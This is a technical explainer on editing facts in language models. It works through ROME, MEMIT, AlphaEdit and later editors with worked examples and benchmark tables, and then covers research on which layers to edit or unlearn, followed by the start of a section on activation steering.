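If all the keys were at right angles, a researcher could change one value without affecting the others. A model stores far more facts than its keys have dimensions, so the keys overlap and every edit affects other facts to some extent. Treating an MLP as a store of keys and values is an idealisation, because nobody trains one on a list of them, and the main support for it is that edits based on it work.

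### Rewriting one fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, inserts one new pair $(k_*, v_*)$. Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris.

**The key.** The activations at "Needle" depend partly on the words before the name. Meng and colleagues therefore had the model generate 50 random texts $x_j$, each 2 to 10 tokens long, placed the subject $s$ after each one, and averaged the activations at its last token:

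$$k_* = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

**The value.** Gradient descent then searches for an MLP output $z$ that makes the model answer "Paris". With $p$ as the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and $p'$ as "Space Needle is a", the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p) \; + \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big),$$

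where $P_z$ is the model's prediction when $z$ replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The second term discourages the model from changing its mind about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The result is $v_*$. No weights have changed yet. Because the search only rewards the right output, $v_*$ may look quite different from the way the model would have encoded "Paris" if it had learned the fact in training.

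**The weights.** The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, here a vector, turns this into an unconstrained problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the equation for the original $W$ removes $V$, which nobody knows. With $C = KK^\top$, the remainder is $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so

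$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The second equation follows from requiring $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The old keys enter the update only through $C$, which is their uncentred covariance up to a constant factor that cancels out. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

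The formula also gives the side effect on any other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\, \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Every key's output moves in the same direction as the edited key's. The fraction is how much of the change spills over to another key, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

### An example with two-dimensional keys

Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The current output for $k_*$ is $(1, 0)$, so the edit must add $(-1, 1)$ to it. Another subject, perhaps a second Seattle landmark, has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$.

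If $C$ is the identity, $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$ and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited key now gives $(0, 1)$, as intended. The neighbour's output moves from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$, a change of $0.8 \times (-1, 1)$.

Now suppose that the two coordinates of the old keys tend to be large together, with

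$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \frac{1}{0.64}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 1/0.64$ gives the update's row vector, $(1, -0.6)$. The spillover onto the neighbour is therefore $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.44$. The covariance tilts the update away from directions where old keys are common, but this increases the spillover onto keys in rarer directions. For $(0.8, -0.6)$, the spillover rises from 0.8 to 1.16.

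A researcher can protect this neighbour by projecting the update off its direction. The part of $k_*$ at right angles to $(0.8, 0.6)$ is $(0.36, -0.48)$. Scaling it so that the edit still has its full effect on $k_*$ gives the row vector $(1, -1.33)$, which leaves the neighbour's output unchanged.

| Update | Row vector | Spillover onto (0.8, 0.6) | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity covariance | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
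| Covariance of 0.6 | (1, −0.6) | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Projection | (1, −1.33) | 0 | 1.67 |

The projected update is larger because it can use only the part of the key that the neighbour does not share. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two keys, the update's size is $1/\sin\theta$, so it grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches zero. A larger update also has more effect on any key that the projection does not protect.

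### Many facts over several layers

An exact constraint becomes awkward with thousands of edits, because some new keys will conflict with one another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which replaces the constraint with a compromise. It minimises the total squared error on old and new pairs together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the gaps between their target values and current outputs, the solution is

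$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[k k^\top].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the old keys count. A typical value is 15,000, which treats the layer as if it held 15,000 earlier associations. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0$ as the identity, the edited key's output would move only halfway to its target, reaching $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the spillover would halve to 0.4. The MEMIT paper suggests that this softer fit explains why ROME's edits worked slightly better than MEMIT's on reworded prompts when there were only a few edits.

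MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J, the researchers used layers 3 to 8. For each fact, they searched for a change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. They then edited the layers from the bottom up. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of $\delta$, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each step they ran the model again, since an edit in layer 3 changes the keys in layer 4. (How to choose the layers is a separate question.)

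### Projecting away from old knowledge

MEMIT still trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off with the projection from the example, applied to many old keys at once. They collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and looked for its null space, the directions at right angles to all of them. If $P$ projects onto those directions, then $PK_0 = 0$, and for any update $\Delta$,

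$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The layer's outputs for the sampled keys stay exactly the same. $P$ does not depend on the new facts, so a researcher computes it only once.

In practice the protection is approximate. With so many keys, hardly any direction is exactly unused, so Fang and colleagues kept every direction in which $K_0K_0^\top$ has an eigenvalue of at most 0.01. They also penalised large updates and changes to the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The resulting update is

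$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P\,(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

The identity matrix $I$, which comes from the penalty on size, makes AlphaEdit's update differ from the projection worked out by hand above. With the same keys and no earlier edits, its row vector is $(0.36, -0.48)/1.36$. The neighbour is still unaffected, but the edited key moves only $0.36/1.36$, or 26%, of the way to its target. The update is 0.44 times the size of the unprojected one, compared with 1.67 times in the hand calculation. The shortfall depends on the length of the projected key, so it may be smaller in real edits.

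AlphaEdit protects old facts by restricting edits to the null space, but this may make the edits easier for later training to erase. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, reduced the success of 100 MEMIT edits by 9.7 percentage points and of AlphaEdit edits by 35.4. The suggested reason is that fine-tuning can freely overwrite directions that carry little of the model's existing knowledge.

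### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test ROME. Its 21,919 records each propose a false fact, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Using false facts makes it unlikely that the model already favoured the new answer. A typical record has two rewordings of the proposed fact, ten prompts about neighbours (other subjects that share the original answer, such as other physicists), and prompts for generating longer text.

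The three main scores compare the probabilities of the new and the original answer. *Efficacy* is the percentage of edited prompts where the new answer is more probable, and *generalisation* is the same percentage for rewordings of those prompts. *Specificity* is the percentage of neighbour prompts where the original answer is still more probable. An older question-answering dataset, zsRE, tests specificity on random unrelated facts, but Meng and colleagues found that this test was not sensitive enough to reveal damage.

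These are historical results from 2022 and 2024:

| Method | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2 XL | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 1 at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL | 1 at a time | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| None | GPT-J | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
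| Fine-tuning | GPT-J | 10,000 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| None | Llama 3 8B | 0 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |

The ROME row for GPT-2 XL covers 7,500 records. After the edit to Pierre Curie, the model wrote about Curie collaborating with a physician. It also credited him with inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with a more constrained form of fine-tuning on 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris does not change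 the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

After 10,000 successive edits, ROME scores near 50 in all three columns, which is what a model would get by choosing between the two answers at random. High scores can also mislead, since fine-tuned GPT-J had the best efficacy at 10,000 edits but could no longer write coherent text.

AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT inserted the facts nearly as well (98.6% efficacy, against 99.8% for AlphaEdit), though its specificity was 12 points lower. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit lowered specificity from 89.5 to 67.9. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, so specificity can still fall for other neighbours of an edited subject.

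Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced these three scores after 2,000 edits, but efficacy had dropped to about 50% by 5,000 edits in all four models they edited that many times. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy, but reached only 45% on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma-2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The formula assumes that the layer adds exactly $\Delta k$ to the stream, and normalisation would rescale it. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that model's efficacy was already near 50% before any edit, so this result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

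### Weight editors since 2025

*EvoEdit* (2025) refines the projection by adapting the null space as edits accumulate, but its CounterFact scores on GPT-2 XL were within a point of AlphaEdit's. Other later methods make larger changes to which side effects an editor is designed to prevent, how it computes the target, and whether it accounts for all edits together.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, argue that AlphaEdit is too restrictive because it keeps a layer's outputs fixed on old inputs even where changing them would do no harm. CrispEdit instead measures how sharply the model's loss on a set of reference tasks would rise in each direction of weight space. It then trains on the new facts by gradient descent and removes the part of each step that points in a sensitive direction. Updates in AlphaEdit's exact null space leave the layer's outputs unchanged, so they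 cannot change the loss, and CrispEdit also permits them. CrispEdit has more room to make the edit because it permits some updates that AlphaEdit does not. Ikram and colleagues report that general ability fell by less than 1% on average. Once they had computed the sensitive directions, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one GPU.

**Faster targets.** ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all need a separate search for each fact's target value, as well as a subject whose last token supplies the key. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, dispense with both. They record the layer's hidden state at the answer's position and the gradient of the loss there. The hidden state shows where to apply the change and the gradient shows in which direction. Before computing the update, they normalise both with a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, which stops the scale from drifting as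 the model changes. If the rows of $H$ are the hidden states and those of $V$ the scaled gradient steps, the update is

$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top V.$$

This is again a penalised least-squares solution, but it takes one forward and one backward pass per fact. Gu and colleagues report that it was more than seven times as fast as the previous best method, used less than a quarter of the memory, and scaled to two million edits. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) also modifies the targets, keeping the search but making each target change as few coordinates as possible so that edits overlap less.

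Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from a large gap between two ways of using the same editor. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 facts when they received them one by one, but batch editing, which solves for all the facts together, still worked at 10,000. Liu and colleagues showed that an editor can process facts one by one and still reach the batch solution. With old and new pairs weighted equally, their rule simplifies to

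$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\, k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top,$$

where $A_0 = K_0K_0^\top$. The matrix $A$ keeps a running total of all old and edited keys, so the editor doesn't have to store the keys themselves. The equivalence is exact only if the editor computes every key and target from a saved copy of the original model. It also breaks when an edit in one layer changes the keys of a later edited layer, as in MEMIT's usual procedure.

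After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT made the new answer the most probable one for 91.3% of CounterFact prompts and 49.0% of rewordings. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. Specificity was already poor after 1,000 edits, when only 11.3% of unrelated prompts kept their original output, and it fell to 8.8% by the end. Batch equivalence reproduces the best solution to MEMIT's objective, so it cannot fix a weakness in that objective.

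The same study compares the older methods by the weight they give to the error on new facts ($\lambda_1$) and the error on old ones ($\lambda_2$). Letting $\lambda_1$ go to infinity gives ROME's exact constraint, and letting $\lambda_2$ go to infinity gives AlphaEdit's null-space constraint, with MEMIT between the two.

### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning looks weak in the CounterFact table, and most editing studies have used it as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this weakness to how those studies ran fine-tuning. The studies trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training passes over the whole dataset several times.

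Yang and colleagues first changed only this order, which raised the success of one standard fine-tuning baseline from between 41% and 80% to at least 99.7% on three models and two datasets. They then updated on small batches of facts instead of single ones, which preserved much more of the model's general ability. Their final method, LocFT-BF, combines both changes and trains only one layer or one matrix within it. For Llama 3 8B, it trains the second matrix of a single MLP, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits.

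They compared it with specialised editors after 3,000 edits. The models had to generate the whole answer, whereas many earlier tests supplied the correct preceding tokens, which makes editors look more successful. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. It includes RLEdit, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks after the CounterFact edits. The score before editing was 57.3.

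| Method | zsRE success | zsRE reworded | CounterFact success | CounterFact reworded | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 68.3 | 31.2 | 56.9 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |

Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, had the highest success rate on every model and dataset they tried. It was less reliable on reworded CounterFact prompts, which in this test put irrelevant text before the question. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 11.8% of these correctly after editing with LocFT-BF, against 40.9% with MEMIT. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are already optimised for such prompts, because they put random text in front when they search for each target. When Yang and colleagues trained LocFT-BF on similar prompts,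 it outperformed both. LocFT-BF also scaled further than the specialised editors they tested. After 100,000 zsRE edits, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 99.8% of the edited prompts and 57.6% of the rewordings correctly, and its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because LocFT-BF can return to every fact many times, while the other editors received the facts in sequence. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that MEMIT would have done much better with all the facts at once. Yang and colleagues also did not report specificity on neighbouring subjects, where fine-tuning had scored worst in 2022. Their benchmarks would detect a model that could no longer do arithmetic or translate, but probably not one that wrongly placed a few other Seattle landmarks in Paris. For inserting a large set of facts that is available in advance,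 well-run fine-tuning is now the baseline that other methods need to outperform. This comparison does not test whether fine-tuning can change one fact as precisely as ROME did.

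## Choosing the layer to edit

ROME, MEMIT and single-layer fine-tuning all require choosing which layers to change. Meng and colleagues chose early-to-middle MLP layers because causal traces, averaged over many facts, were strongest there. If tracing finds the right place to edit, editing a fact should work best in the layers where that fact's own trace is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this and found almost no relationship between the strength of a fact's trace at a layer and the success of editing it there.

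### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase and colleagues used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They applied ROME to each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

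An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.98, which is the increase (0.96) divided by the largest possible increase (0.98). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compares this score with the fraction of the original answer's probability recovered by restoring clean MLP outputs around the same layer.

In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all nine layers tested, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

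The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because most of it comes from the last layer, where the edit could hardly work. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer, so there was little variation among them for the trace to explain. The reported prediction errors imply that the average at layer 28, the last, was close to zero. This is expected, because ROME changes the MLP's output at the end of the subject's name, and no attention follows the last MLP to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

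The main conclusion still holds on tests with more variation. On reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance by 0.2 percentage points on the original prompts. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting states to zero instead of restoring them.

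### Making the edit more like the trace

The mismatch might arise because causal tracing restores a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and constrained fine-tuning of five layers. The table gives the range across these four methods of the share of variance explained by the layer, and the largest amount that the trace added.

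| Task | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer | Most the trace added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make a false answer more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the corrupted run's answer more likely | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
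| Fact Forcing | Make the true answer more likely when the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

The Fact Erasure row is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help most with removing it. The trace was most useful in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy subject, which only this task shares with causal tracing. Changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, had made little difference in the other tasks. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even in that task, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using each fact's trace to choose the layer.

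Traces averaged over many facts can still help in choosing the layer to edit, as they did in the masked diffusion model LLaDA, though they helped much less in Dream.

### How an edit can work away from the store

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because information builds up gradually in the residual stream, an edit to one layer could override what several others contribute.

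Suppose a middle layer writes "Seattle" into the residual stream at the end of "Space Needle". A later layer can override that signal by writing its negative and adding a stronger signal for "Paris". This later layer must come before the last attention heads that read the subject's state, or the change won't reach the end of the prompt.

Editing an earlier layer can redirect the lookup instead. The edit changes the state that the middle layer receives, so the key no longer matches the Space Needle's. If the new key resembles that of a Paris landmark, the unedited middle layer will supply "Paris".

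ROME can use either route because its search for a target value accepts any MLP output that makes the remaining layers produce "Paris". This may also explain why the place where information enters the stream mattered less than one might expect in the experiments by Hase and colleagues. They raise this as a puzzle because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

Either route can leave the old association in the weights, so a differently worded question or a little further training might make the model answer "Seattle" again. The rewrite score cannot detect this because it measures only the new answer's probability on the prompt used for the edit.

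### Edits aimed at the lookup stage

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested how well edits at different sites in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B withstand attempts to recover the old answer. They argue that methods which rank components by their effect on the output tend to pick the late components that extract an answer. This leaves the earlier MLPs that look up the fact unchanged, so the model can still reach the fact by another route.

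They located the lookup MLPs differently for each of two datasets. For the dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes on every layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they used path patching twice, first to find the heads and MLPs that affect the answer directly, then to find the MLPs that affect it through those components.

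Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen components to change 16 or 64 facts. They compared the lookup sites with sites found by causal tracing or attribution patching and with random sites, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal. On the prompts used for training, edits at all the sites worked about equally well. On multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, models edited at the lookup sites gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other sites.

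They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits.

A related experiment tested unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular information. In this case, the information was which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport, so lower is better.

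| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

On multiple choice, editing the lookup MLPs beat editing the causal-tracing sites by 74 points but beat training the whole model by only 9, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a bad site. Training the whole model was also competitive in the retraining test. On CounterFact, retraining restored no more than 7% accuracy at any site, so that test does not distinguish between the sites.

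These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether causal tracing of a fact predicts how well an edit works on the edited prompt. Guo and colleagues used harder tests and a different method for finding where to edit. In both studies, causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the models look up facts. Later researchers removed this uncertainty by training information into weights they had chosen in advance.

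Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B facts about fictional writers by training only a random 10% of the columns in the MLPs' second matrices. They then tried to remove those facts by running unlearning on either the same columns or a different random 10%. With four unlearning methods, they found no significant difference in the trade-off between forgetting the facts and keeping other knowledge (every p-value was above 0.3). Three existing localisation methods did worse than random columns.

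Unlearning usually trains only on the model's final output, which might have hidden an advantage of the columns that held the facts. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each layer's MLP outputs to match those of a model that had never seen the facts. The other columns could reproduce those outputs about as well.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, found evidence for precise targeting. They trained personal details of fictional people into scattered sets of individual weights in two OLMo models. They measured how well the changes made by unlearning picked out those weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 when removing email addresses, while a method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915.

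They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked 200 times for each forgotten detail. The restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best unrestricted method resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

Neither study isolates the effect of location on resistance to retraining. Lee and colleagues compared the correct weights with random ones under the same training method, but did not try to recover the information by retraining. Boglioni and colleagues did try, but their restricted method also used a different training objective from its strongest rival, so the location may not be the only cause of its robustness. In both studies the planted information was spread over many layers, so they test whether knowing the exact weights helps, not which layer is best to edit.

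Hong and colleagues took a third approach, looking for vectors in a trained model's weights that encode recognisable concepts. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), they report that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, and that directly removing the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. These results support Guo and colleagues' view that a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold it.

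Knowing exactly where a fact is stored may not identify the best place to edit it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in added LoRA matrices. Their localisation score distinguished the two almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1). Yet only 17 of 36 facts were best unlearned where they were stored. Training LoRA matrices worked better for 35 of the 36, so always doing that would have beaten editing wherever the fact was stored.

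Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update itself. Suppose that a small unlearning step of size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta u$, and let $\nabla \ell$ be the gradient of some loss. If the step changes only a group of weights $g$, that loss changes by about

$$-\eta\, \langle \nabla_g \ell,\, u_g \rangle.$$

They calculate this for the facts to be forgotten, for knowledge the model should keep, and for neutral text. The score of a group is then

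$$s(g) = \frac{\text{forgetting} - \max(\text{damage},\, 0)}{|\text{effect on neutral text}| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one group offers 8 units of forgetting with 6 of damage, and another offers 5 with 1 of damage. If both affect neutral text by 1 unit, their scores are about 2 and 4, so the second group is better even though the first has more influence on the fact.

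In tests on fictional authors, this score, together with a later check on the chosen weights, did better than most alternatives. But it beat a random choice of weights by only 0.005 to 0.007 points on a combined measure of forgetting and damage. It beat choosing weights by where the information was stored by 0.033 to 0.162 points, so choosing by storage location again did worse than choosing at random. The best weights also depended on the unlearning objective, and the sets chosen for two similar objectives overlapped by only about 14%.

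### Two routes to a newly learned fact

A model may also use more than one site to retrieve the same fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied this by fine-tuning models on facts about films and then combining the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. They can switch between the two at each token. For component $c$ at position $t$, the combined model uses

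$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1, \\ \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is the researcher's choice. Activation patching overwrites whatever earlier layers have written into the patched state. Grafting leaves that information in place and changes only the computation applied to it.

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model which two actors star together in a film, and the prompt names one and asks for the other. Nief and colleagues used the fine-tuned weights only while the model processed the first actor's name and the final token. This nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy in all four models they tested. Accuracy was near zero when they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those positions.

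For some models and prompts, either the name's position or the position just before the answer was enough on its own. The model can therefore add the new information while reading the name, or retrieve it just before answering, even when the name carries no trace of it. This late retrieval was stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and in the two newer models it relied mainly on the attention output matrices and MLPs in the last quarter of the layers.

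An edit aimed at the end of the subject's name could therefore leave late retrieval intact. Nief and colleagues did not test this directly, and facts learned by fine-tuning may behave differently from those learned in the original training. When they trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the two positions together still nearly restored its accuracy, but each was weaker alone.

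### Different depths for different kinds of learning

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (July 2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati compared five kinds of learning. They trained LoRA matrices in an early, middle or late quarter of the layers, or in all of them. They tested whether the model had learned the material, could apply it in new contexts, and avoided applying it where it did not belong.

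For teaching Llama-3.1-8B new facts, training only the late layers worked better than training only the early ones. Accuracy was 52.1% against 32.4% on direct and reworded questions, and 63.1% against 20.4% in new contexts. Training all layers raised these scores to 89.6% and 82.0%, but training only the late layers was 23.8 percentage points better at avoiding misapplication of the facts.

The results by layer differed for other kinds of learning. Early layers were enough to learn a new word for a known concept (97.2%, against 99.7% for all layers), but the model then transferred the word poorly. For rules of behaviour, late layers were best for learning the action, while middle layers were better for learning when to withhold it. For causal rules and multi-step procedures, the middle layers gave the best transfer of any single region.

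The result for facts seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' success in layers 2 to 8, near the bottom of the model, but the two studies used different tasks. Guo and colleagues replaced facts the models already knew and tested whether the old answers remained, while Ramnauth and Scassellati taught invented facts that had no old answer to remove. The two groups also trained different sets of weights, and neither tested which difference explains the apparent conflict.

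Ramnauth and Scassellati tried five model families, and in all of them late layers worked better than early ones for facts in new contexts. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in their results (34.2%) than what the model was learning (25.0%), so a layer that works in one model is only a starting point for another.

### A procedure for choosing

Tracing still helps narrow the search. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it helped Meng and colleagues find the right token for ROME, and that editing experiments then confirmed that MLPs were a better target than attention. The final choice of layer should come from testing the edit at different layers.

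1. Trace a few hundred facts of the kind to be edited and average the results. Use them to propose a band of layers, not a separate layer for each fact. If the aim is to remove old knowledge, use path patching to add the MLPs that feed the extraction heads.
2. Add several layers outside the band, a random set of the same size, and all MLPs together as comparisons. If there are too many candidates to try, a score based on the predicted effect of the update can shorten the list.
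3. Decide which tests the edit must pass before seeing any results. A correction needs to work on rewordings and leave neighbouring facts alone. A removal also needs to survive multiple-choice questions and retraining.
4. Try every candidate on a set of facts reserved for this purpose, and tune the training settings separately for each. Guo and colleagues' results for 16 CounterFact edits in Gemma-7B show why. At a learning rate of 0.0001, accuracy on the facts to be kept was 70% after training the lookup MLPs and 9% after training the whole model. At 0.000005, both kept at least 98%.
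5. Discard any site that fails a required test, then choose the best of the rest on the test that matters most. The tests can favour different layers. Hase and colleagues found that later layers were generally better at preserving the model's description of the subject, whereas their other measures tended to favour earlier ones.
6. Confirm the choice on facts that played no part in the search. If training all the MLPs passes the same tests equally well, there is little reason to prefer a single layer unless the size or cost of the edit matters.

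## Changing a concept in the activations

Steering changes a model's activations instead of its weights. It suits properties that vary from input to input, such as who owns a square on a game board.

### Four ways to change a state

Let $h$ be a state and $v$ a direction of length 1 that represents the concept. The common interventions all have the form

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

and differ in how they set $c$.

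| Intervention | Value of $c$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction | $\alpha$, a fixed strength | The component along $v$ rises by $\alpha$ |
| Project the direction out | $-\,v \cdot h$ | The component becomes 0 |
| Set a feature to the value $a$ | $a - z_f$, with $z_f$ its current activation | The feature contributes as if its activation were $a$ |
| Swap in the value from run A | $v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h$ | The component takes its value from run A |

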